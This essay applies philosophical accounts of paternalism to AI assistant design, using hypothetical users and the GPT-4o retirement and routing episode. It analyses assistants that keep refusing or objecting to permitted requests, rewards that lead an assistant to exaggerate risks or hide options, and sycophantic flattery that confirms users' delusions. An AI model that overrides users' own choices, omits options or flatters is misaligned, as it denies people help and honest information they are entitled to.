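The philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted a mild form of paternalism called soft paternalism. On this view, if people are not acting fully voluntarily, others may inform them or point out a flaw in their reasoning, but must respect the voluntary choice that follows. Mill imagined a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist who could not warn him would hold him back to find out whether he knew about the damage. A hard paternalist thinks it can be right to stop him even if he knows.

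A soft paternalist would let the assistant tell Ruth once that reassurance may prolong her anxiety. If she already knows this and still wants reassurance, only a hard paternalist can defend an assistant that keeps refusing. But someone has to decide whether an anxious person's request at eleven at night is fully voluntary, and a developer who treated every unwise request as involuntary would be a hard paternalist in practice.

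Philosophers disagree about why paternalism is wrong. Dworkin's definition puts interference with liberty first. In an earlier essay, *Paternalism*, he found two arguments in Mill against such interference. One is that it tends to do more harm than good, which supports only a presumption against it. The other is that free choice has a value of its own.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin holds that paternalists substitute their own judgement for another person's on a matter that is the other person's to decide. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) defends a version of this account and uses it to explain how even an offer can be paternalistic. Bribing a friend to do what is good for him takes away none of his options, but it gives him a reason to act that has nothing to do with whether the act is worth doing.

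The political philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that paternalism is wrong because the paternalist judges an adult unable to pursue his or her own good, through poor reasoning, weak will or badly managed emotions. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, objects that this judgement may be justified, and that it is hard to see how acting on a justified belief could be wrong just because of its content. Everyone makes practical mistakes, and people can have equal moral status without having equally good judgement. Turner accepts that paternalism can lower someone's standing in other people's eyes, but thinks this risk depends on how the paternalist acts.

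### Is pushing back paternalistic?

An assistant can influence its users without refusing anything. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) observes that alignment methods tend to treat safety and autonomy as a binary choice, and leave the responses between compliance and refusal largely unspecified. For example, a developer might train an assistant to object and then comply. Whether this is paternalistic depends on the account of paternalism and on how the assistant objects.

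| What the assistant does | Interferes with liberty? | Substitutes its judgement? | Implies that the user is incapable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells Mara a risk she may not know, then helps | No | No | No |
| Repeats its objection every evening after Ruth asks it to stop | Only slightly | Probably | Probably |
| Makes Ruth answer five questions before it helps | Yes, by imposing a condition | Yes, if she has already decided | Depends on the purpose of the questions |
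| Hides an option that might tempt Mara | Yes, if she has a right to know | Yes | Yes, if the developer expects her to choose badly |

The warning to Mara is acceptable on every account. Dworkin thinks a warning label on a cigarette packet leaves a smoker's liberty and autonomy intact. Cholbi explains that giving people reasons usually answers the charge of paternalism, because it lets them show that they can judge for themselves. *SIGMA* (2026), which trains a model to follow a written specification, includes a similar rule that the assistant should make risks clear and then respect the user's choice on matters that are legitimately the user's to decide.

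But giving someone reasons can also be disrespectful. Tsai, another philosopher, argues that rational persuasion may be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of someone's ability to weigh the evidence. Cholbi gives the example of flooding a person with relevant reasons while subtly pressing for a quick decision. A reply to Tsai, *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), agrees that persuasion can be objectionable but says it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. Suppose the developer fully trusts Ruth's judgement, but the assistant keeps arguing after she asks it to stop. This is wrong under the reply's explanation but may not be under Tsai's.

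Withholding criticism can also be paternalistic. Galley argues in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that we have a moral obligation, which other reasons can outweigh, not to give up on persuading others merely because we distrust their capacity to respond to moral reasons. Galley is writing about moral questions, but the point extends to advice. If an assistant praises Mara's plan because its developer assumes that users can't bear criticism, the developer has judged her incapable without asking her. Ruth's case is different because she has asked for reassurance.

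Cholbi also explains why some kinds of influence are worse than others. He describes a recovered alcoholic who deceives her adult son to keep him from drinking. She could hide a friend's invitation to a bar when he has already decided not to drink, which interferes only with how he carries out his decision. She could exaggerate the dangers of alcohol, which interferes with how he weighs his options. Or she could keep him from ever seeing drinking as an option, which Cholbi considers the deepest intrusion. If Mara asked an assistant what she might do next and it never mentioned self-employment, it would intrude in this last way, and she would be unlikely to notice.

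What the developer rewards therefore matters as much as its estimate of the user's interests. If it rewards replies for naming the main risk, the assistant has done its job once it has told Mara about that risk. If it rewards conversations after which users stay in their jobs, the assistant gains from anything that keeps Mara in hers, including exaggeration and omission. Both rewards could rest on the same estimate of her interests, but only the second trains the assistant to take the decision away from her.

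### Guessing from other people

Owen's complaint would stand even if paternalism were harmless, because the advice is wrong for him. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule fits a particular person just because it is accurate on average. The decision-maker must first take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and must take more care when the possible harm is greater. They are writing about decisions people can't ignore, such as those on loans and bail. Owen can ignore a recipe, so a quick check may be enough, but advice about his medication would need a more careful one.

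People can be exceptions because their circumstances are rare in the data, because the model is too simple to capture them, or because the developer trained it on a different population. Sometimes the relevant fact is missing, as when Owen's request for a soup recipe looks like everyone else's. Cen and Raghavan require the decision-maker to consider how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm an error would do, without requiring people in Owen's position to prove that the rule was wrong for them.

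Suppose 1 user in 500 needs extra salt. A low-salt recipe makes each of these users 50 units worse off and everyone else 1 unit better off. The average benefit is 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 50 = 0.898, so a developer who maximised the average would give everyone the recipe. If the assistant first asked about medical diets, it could spare the users who need extra salt. If asking annoyed each user by 0.05 units, the average benefit would rise to 0.998 − 0.05 = 0.948. Asking raises the average whenever the annoyance per user is less than 0.002 × 50 = 0.1 units. If the annoyance were 0.2 units, asking would lower the average, but the duty that Cen and Raghavan describe might still require it because the harm to Owen is serious.

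The problem is worse when many people rely on the same system. Human advisers make different mistakes, so a second doctor may notice what the first one missed. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a popular hiring algorithm that underrates someone, who is then turned down for one job after another. A widely used assistant could give Owen the same bad advice every time he asked.

An obvious remedy is to learn more about each user, but this can make imposing a proxy more insulting. Quong thinks that a friend's paternalism is easier to justify than the state's, because the friend knows the person while the state applies one blunt rule to everyone. Turner argues the opposite. A state that subsidises a nature park to encourage visits makes no judgement about anyone in particular, but a friend who offers you $50 to visit because she thinks you are wrong to find the park worthless insults you, and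 her detailed knowledge of you makes the insult worse.

One company trains an assistant for millions of people, but the assistant remembers what Ruth told it and addresses her alone. A warning based on a stored profile that rated her as emotionally fragile would single her out, while a general notice about reassurance would not. A developer could partly resolve the conflict by using what people disclose about their circumstances, such as Owen's diet, without scoring their competence. This would not help with users like the gambler who asks at night how to win back his losses, because his circumstances matter largely for what they suggest about his self-control.

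### Is a preference-based proxy neutral?

Defenders of stated preferences may think they avoid these problems, because a developer who gives people what they ask for can give Daniel his hard floor and Ruth her reassurance without taking sides between ways of life.

A reward model fitted to pooled votes favours the preferences of the majority. If most raters like comfort, it will score comfortable suggestions highly for Daniel too. Gabriel argues more generally that learning from people's behaviour does not avoid the question of values, because someone still has to decide whose behaviour to learn from and whether to leave anyone out. A developer might intend to be neutral between ways of life, and the training might still make some of them harder to follow.

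Training on each user's own ratings would help Daniel but do less for people who don't want the assistant to serve their impulses. The gambler who asked to be refused at night may still give every refusal a thumbs-down, and Mara may give low ratings to the challenges she asked for. A reward based on such ratings favours a life of impulse over one of self-discipline. A developer who follows the standing request instead has no neutral way to decide whether it still holds when the user takes it back.

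Economists have argued about how many people want to limit their own future options. Christian Schubert, a critic of Sugden, thinks that a policy of expanding people's opportunities neglects those who want to develop by setting such limits. Sugden replies in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that his approach leaves room for self-development, and that fewer people want these limits than Schubert suggests.

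The evidence on self-control supports both sides. When the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue with self-control, 70% agreed. Sugden objects that this sets a very low bar, and that the question began by telling people that many others have such issues. He prefers to look at behavior, and cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users whose "panic button" lets gamblers lock themselves out. Gamblers locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or 0.11% of users. Even if every lock came from a different person, that would be under 6% of users in a year. But the number of locks understates how many people want limits, because pressing the button takes some of the self-control they lack. And if neutrality means treating every way of life fairly, a developer can't achieve it by showing that its proxy fails only a few people.

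### "As judged by themselves"

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler offer a standard developers might use to decide when they may steer people. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, they recommend changing how choices are presented, without forbidding any option, to make people better off "as judged by themselves". A developer could follow this standard by training an assistant to steer Mara only in ways she would agree had made her better off.

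The standard works well in many cases. Sunstein's *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'* (2017) describes a heart patient who wants to take his medicine but forgets, and is glad when his doctor texts him reminders. A smoker who has tried and failed to quit is glad when graphic warnings finally make him stop. Both wanted the result before anyone nudged them.

In other cases the nudge creates the preference. Thomas, who is unsure about an operation, has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. He is equally content either way. Mara's case could be similar: reply A might lead her to start a business that she comes to love, and reply B might lead her to stay in her job and feel relieved, so the standard would approve of both replies. Sunstein accepts that the standard gives no unique answer in such cases, although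 it still excludes outcomes that people would dislike. To choose among the rest, he would investigate people's welfare directly or find out what informed people choose when they have to decide for themselves. A developer who did this would again be estimating interests or informed preferences.

In *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, a reply to Sunstein, Sugden (2017) distinguishes two standards that the title phrase could mean. On the natural reading, a nudger must respect people's judgements about their own welfare even when he disagrees with them. But Sunstein also writes that welfare is the real aim and that people's judgements are a good test of it, which means an expert with better evidence could overrule them. Sugden adds that Thomas's contentment may not last, because shortly before the operation he might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. A standard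 based on his judgements must specify which of them counts. Sugden thinks that Sunstein and Thaler need an inner rational chooser to settle this, and he and his co-authors doubt that one exists.

Sugden's criticism shows that the standard can't rank outcomes that a person would endorse equally, but the standard can still rule some outcomes out. An assistant that pressed comfort on Daniel would fail, because he never comes to welcome it, and so would one whose recipes made Owen ill. Ruth's case is harder. If the assistant withholds reassurance and a month later she is glad that it did, she is better off by her later judgement. But she had said that the decision was hers, without denying that she would be better off, and a standard of welfare doesn't address that claim, whoever applies it.

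The same disagreement appears in the debate about AI "choice engines", which recommend products or plans while leaving people free to choose. Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (2026) argues that these tools could correct people's errors while preserving their autonomy and respecting their dignity. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that letting people opt out does not make such steering libertarian, and criticises Sunstein for reading Mill as mainly concerned with who has the best information. This criticism matters more as assistants improve. If the only reason to let Ruth choose is that she knows her own life best, that reason weakens once an assistant can predict her moods better than she can.

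### Protecting other people

Many limits on what users can get protect other people, and so are not paternalistic. If Mara asks for help hiding debts from a lender, an assistant that declines is protecting the lender. Ruth's complaint does not apply in this case, because the lender's money isn't Mara's to risk.

The user is often not the person at risk. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) studies assistants that advise caregivers about patients. In its test conversations, a simulated caregiver may press for an inferior treatment by saying that it is the only manageable one, or that it is closely tied to their beliefs about responsible care. An assistant that resists this pressure puts the patient's interests ahead of the caregiver's preference. The caregiver could reasonably complain if the assistant ignored what is practical at home, but could not claim that the patient's treatment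 was a purely personal choice.

Some rules that seem to protect others are paternalistic. Suppose a developer forbids business customers to build a companion app that agrees with everything its users say. The rule restricts the businesses in order to protect the users, which Dworkin calls "impure" paternalism. A ban on making cigarettes is also impure paternalism if smokers know the risks and consent to them. To rebut the charge of paternalism, the developer would need to show that users of the app did not understand what they were getting, or that it harmed people who had never agreed to use it.

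A person's future self should not count as a third party. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World?*, separates costs that people impose on others from "internalities", those they impose on their own future selves. Mara at 30 has a claim to shape her own later life that she does not have over a stranger's. If Mara at 60 counted as a third party, nearly every paternalistic measure would become protection of others. Developers can also have reasons that concern nobody's welfare in particular, such as honesty. An assistant that won't tell Ruth she has certainly passed, because that would be a lie, can still comfort her honestly.

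### What each position owes the people it overrides

Any reward will go against some users' wishes, and developers owe those users different things depending on how they justify it.

| What the developer rewards | Who may be overridden | What the developer owes them |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | People outvoted by other raters, and people who asked for limits on their own impulses | Weight for their own standing requests, and no claim that the reward is neutral |
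| Informed preferences | People whose present choice rests on a mistake | The missing facts, and acceptance of their answer once they have considered them |
| Estimated interests | People who reject the estimate or the developer's authority to act on it | Reasons, evidence that the estimate applies to them, and a way to overrule it |
| Agreed principles | People who lost the argument over a principle | A justification they could reasonably accept, and a way to contest the principle |

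A developer that rewards estimated interests has the most to justify, because it can't point to the user's own choice or to an agreement. Laukkonen and colleagues would reduce this burden by letting users choose the goals, which they call "consented guidance" as opposed to "technocratic imposition". Daniel could authorise an assistant to keep him to his fasts, and Ruth could decline to have one manage her anxiety. Anderson and colleagues want the assistant to give brief reasons for its objections, based on the user's stated goals or the evidence, and to let the user overrule it. They admit that some paternalism would remain even in an opt-in mode, because defaults and labels also steer people.

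Philosophers disagree about whether a large enough benefit can justify overriding someone who has understood and refused. A strict Kantian says no, because overriding the person would treat them as a mere means to their own good. Cholbi thinks paternalism is presumptively wrong but can be justified, depending on how large the benefit is and how deeply the act intrudes on the person's reasoning. On his view, a developer might be justified in having the assistant repeat to Daniel a warning about a lethal fast, but not in having it hide from him that such fasts exist.

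It is also unclear what counts as consent. Ruth accepted the terms of service and keeps using the assistant, but she may not know that the developer trained it to withhold reassurance. Even if she does, she might stay because every assistant she can afford does the same. Her consent means more if she knows which behaviour the developer rewards and can switch to an assistant trained differently.

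## What designs can offer users who reject the proxy

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that there was no transition period and that existing GPT-4o conversations would reopen in GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon agreed to bring the model back. By 12 August, subscribers could select it again, on plans that started at $20 a month according to VentureBeat. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it again.

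Subscribers who chose GPT-4o did not always get it. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it planned to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons at length before replying, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch applied to one message at a time. He added that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, so users who didn't ask might never learn of the switch.

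On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, so the promised notice was 15 days. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it. The campaign was still going in October, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that people could run it themselves. Software developers can still pay to use GPT-4o in their own products, but that access ends on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

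### What the protesters objected to

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it, usually for work. Some users objected mainly to losing the choice of model. One compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% versus 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users.

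For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the style or quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Among posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% asked for access to the model. These percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far reported reliability checks only for the reasons, on a sample of 200.

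These complaints resemble those of Daniel, Ruth and Owen. A user who says a friendship with GPT-4o is good for them, whatever OpenAI thinks, disagrees about what a good life contains, as Daniel does. A user who wants to pick the model themselves has the same complaint as Ruth. A writer whose work suffers with GPT-5, even though it suits most people better, is an exception, like Owen.

### What OpenAI gave as its reasons

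OpenAI retired GPT-4o for mostly practical reasons. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, newer models had settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and the company wanted to focus on the models most people use. But 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and by then GPT-4o was no longer the default and free accounts couldn't use it.

OpenAI did appeal to users' welfare when it explained the routing, saying that reasoning models follow its safety guidelines more consistently. Wu adds that OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Altman, quoted by PC Gamer, said in August 2025 that he wanted ChatGPT to push back on users so that they got "what they really want". That is close to what the protester's tyrannical parent says, although Altman also spoke of users' long-term well-being "however they define it".

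There was some reason for concern about GPT-4o beyond the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The Decoder reports that a victims' group had collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so it would probably account for most such cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models. Some users also credited it with helping them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who said it had helped them through anxiety and depression.

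### Comparing the designs

If people object to a reward based on their interests, a developer could give them several ways to avoid it. The table compares what each would do for Daniel, Ruth and Owen.

| Design | Daniel | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in well-being mode | Leaves it off, or asks it to keep him to his fasts | Leaves it off | May get low-salt recipes in the ordinary mode too |
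| Well-being mode with an opt-out | Gets advice about comfort until he finds the setting | Has to refuse something she never requested | Can turn it off, with the same risk afterwards |
| Stated reasons and an override | Can reject the assumption behind the advice | Can insist on reassurance | Can spot the mistake and correct it |
| Personal reward model | Gets replies that fit his own ratings | Gets reassurance once she has rated enough replies | Gets saltier recipes if his ratings reveal the need |
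| Another provider | Gains if a rival trains its assistant differently | Gains if a rival lets her decide | Gains little if rivals rely on the same averages |

Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in mode in which users choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. The provider would explain in plain language when the assistant will disagree in each role, and disclose what it optimises each role for. Mara could then pick a coach for her business plan and a concierge for her spreadsheets.

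Anderson and colleagues also want a well-being mode to detect patterns across a conversation, including repeated requests for reassurance. The assistant might name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different role. If Ruth had chosen this mode, she could hear the concern and still say no. Her answer would have to carry over to later conversations, because having to repeat it every evening would be little better than the nightly objections she complained about. OpenAI's routing offered users less control. They could ask which model had answered, but the company had said their choice of model would not prevent the switch.

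A personal reward model scores replies for one user. A simple version starts with the reward that everyone shares and gives the user's own ratings more weight as they accumulate:

personal score = (1 − w) × shared score + w × own score, with w = n / (n + 20)

Here n is the number of ratings the user has given, and the developer chose 20 to control how quickly the shared score loses influence. Suppose the shared reward scores a reassuring reply to Ruth 0.4 below one that withholds reassurance, while her own ratings put it 1 above. The replies tie after eight ratings, when w is 8/28, and the reassuring reply scores higher from the ninth. The shared assistant can draft several replies and the system can send Ruth the one with the highest personal score, so the developer doesn't have to train a separate assistant for her.

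There is some evidence that people like assistants that learn from ratings. In an experiment in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), users preferred replies from models fine-tuned on users' preference data to those from models given the information only in their instructions. But a personal reward is still a preference-based proxy, so it doesn't help people like the gambler, who asked for limits on his own impulses.

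Few of the protesters discussed changing provider, though it seems the simplest remedy. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai suggests that many users saw their companion as inseparable from that model. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". The posts may understate how many people switched, since people who were happy elsewhere had little reason to keep posting. If OpenAI published the weights, people could keep the model whatever the company decided, but the company could then no longer correct the model's faults or send a user in crisis to a safer one.

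### A trial of personalisation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a way to fit an assistant to its user with fewer resources, by adding information about the person to the model's instructions instead of changing the reward. In their trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and the control group's had no personal information.

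People noticed the personalisation, but neither kind made them feel significantly closer to the chatbot, find it more useful or competent, or consider its replies more appropriate. Neither kind significantly affected how much they regretted sharing information or how many of the chatbot's impossible suggestions they accepted. Closeness, perceived usefulness and perceived competence rose over the five days in all three groups, which suggests that repeated use was the cause.

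The groups differed only on advice and disclosure. After the first session, both groups with personalised chatbots were less willing than the control group to take their chatbot's advice, though the questionnaire group's willingness then rose faster. The memory group's chatbot relied on earlier conversations and had none to use in that session, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the gap, rather than stored information about users. Over the week, the memory group's disclosure of personal details increased faster than the control group's, but they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. The control and memory groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while the questionnaire group did not.

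The trial did not single out people who rejected the chatbot's idea of good advice, and with about 330 people in each group it could have missed small effects. Akbulut and colleagues note that fine-tuning or personal reward models might produce different results. Still, participants felt that the personalised chatbots knew them but did not find the replies any more appropriate, so a developer shouldn't assume that Ruth will stop objecting once the assistant has more information about her.

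### Imposing a mode on 100 users

Suppose a well-being mode would make each of 70 users in 100 better off by 2 units and each of the other 30 worse off by 3. The developer can impose it on everyone, let users opt in, or turn it on by default and let users opt out. Assume that anyone who doesn't use the mode neither gains nor loses, and that only the 70 would ever opt in.

| Design | Who uses the mode | Total benefit |
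|---|---|---|
| Imposed | All 100 | 70 × 2 − 30 × 3 = 50 |
| Opt-in, low take-up | 25 of the 70 | 25 × 2 = 50 |
| Opt-in, high take-up | 50 of the 70 | 50 × 2 = 100 |
| Opt-out | All of the 70, and 15 of the 30 who don't leave | 70 × 2 − 15 × 3 = 95 |

The opt-in mode does better than the imposed one if more than 25 of the 70 people choose it, or about 36%. To beat the opt-out version in the table, it would need 48 of them, or about 69%. Anderson and colleagues give no figures for how many people would choose such a mode, so nobody knows whether a real product would pass either threshold.

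Users who reject the proxy also dispute the numbers. Daniel may say that constant pressure towards comfort leaves him 5 units worse off, not 3. If the other 29 agree, the imposed mode has a total of 140 − 150 = −10. The developer may reply that the 30 are mistaken and gain 1 unit each, which would bring the imposed mode's total to 170. The opt-in mode can't match that, because even if all the other 70 users opt in, its total is only 140. The calculation can't settle the dispute with Daniel because it starts from an estimate of his interests that he rejects. Ruth might accept every number and still deny that other people's gains entitle the developer to decide for her.

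### Defaults and people who don't opt in

Many users never change a setting, so the default can matter more than the range of options. This may partly explain GPT-4o's small share of use in early 2026, although many people probably preferred the newer models. A developer could avoid setting a default by asking everyone to choose a role when they first open the app. The names and order of the roles would still influence people's choices. For example, few people would want to turn down a role called "well-being mode". Anderson and colleagues want providers to audit these design choices as well.

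An opt-in mode can also produce less benefit than an imposed one even when take-up is high. Suppose that, of the 70 users who would benefit, 60 would gain 1 unit each and 10 would gain 8 each, for the same total of 140. If 45 of the 60 opt in and none of the 10 do, take-up is 64%, well above the 36% threshold, but the total benefit is only 45, compared with 50 from imposing the mode.

The people who most need an assistant to disagree with them may be those who most enjoy its agreement, so they could easily leave a coaching mode off. *"I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits"* (Caddy, 2026) reports on people who love the constant praise that others find annoying. Someone whose delusion a chatbot keeps confirming has even less reason to look for a coach. A developer could invite such people to try the mode without switching it on for them. That would respect their choice but would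 probably miss some of those in most danger.

### Children and people in crisis

Objections to paternalism usually assume a competent adult, so developers have more freedom to restrict what children can do. OpenAI's parental controls, announced in September 2025, let parents link their account to the account of a child aged 13 or over and turn off features such as memory. Age-appropriate rules are on by default, and the system can notify parents if it detects that their child is in acute distress. OpenAI has also added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec.

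OpenAI has moved towards fewer restrictions for adults. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults, under the slogan "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). To tell adults from teenagers, OpenAI estimates users' ages, and an adult mistaken for a teenager may have to give up some privacy to prove their age.

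Even a soft paternalist could accept temporarily switching people in crisis to a more careful model, since they may not be acting fully voluntarily. But conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are extremely rare, according to OpenAI, which makes it hard to switch only the right people. If 100 in every 100,000 conversations involve a crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the rest, it would flag 90 conversations correctly and 999 by mistake. About 11 of every 12 people it switched would not be in crisis. The switch may still be justified if it saves lives, but letting people who are merely sad override it would also let people in danger do so.

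### One model for many users

Most of these designs rely on the same underlying model. A warmth setting can change how that model sounds without restoring what people valued in an older one, which may be why people still commonly complained that there was no equivalent replacement. Keeping a model's name available isn't enough either. Wu notes that in February 2026 OpenAI removed the later version of GPT-4o that it had offered to developers, and that it never released a fixed copy of that version. The newest fixed copy of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, so developers who still have access to GPT-4o can't use the version that many protesters missed.

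Personal rewards have a similar limit when they are used only to choose among drafts from a shared model. Suppose training has made that model write comforting replies so often that just 1 draft in 100 takes Daniel's fasting seriously. If the system writes eight drafts per question, the chance that at least one suits him is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. Reaching 50% would take 69 drafts. The developer could instead train and maintain a separate model for people like Daniel, but the cost would be hard to justify for a small group. OpenAI cited low use as a reason for retiring GPT-4o.
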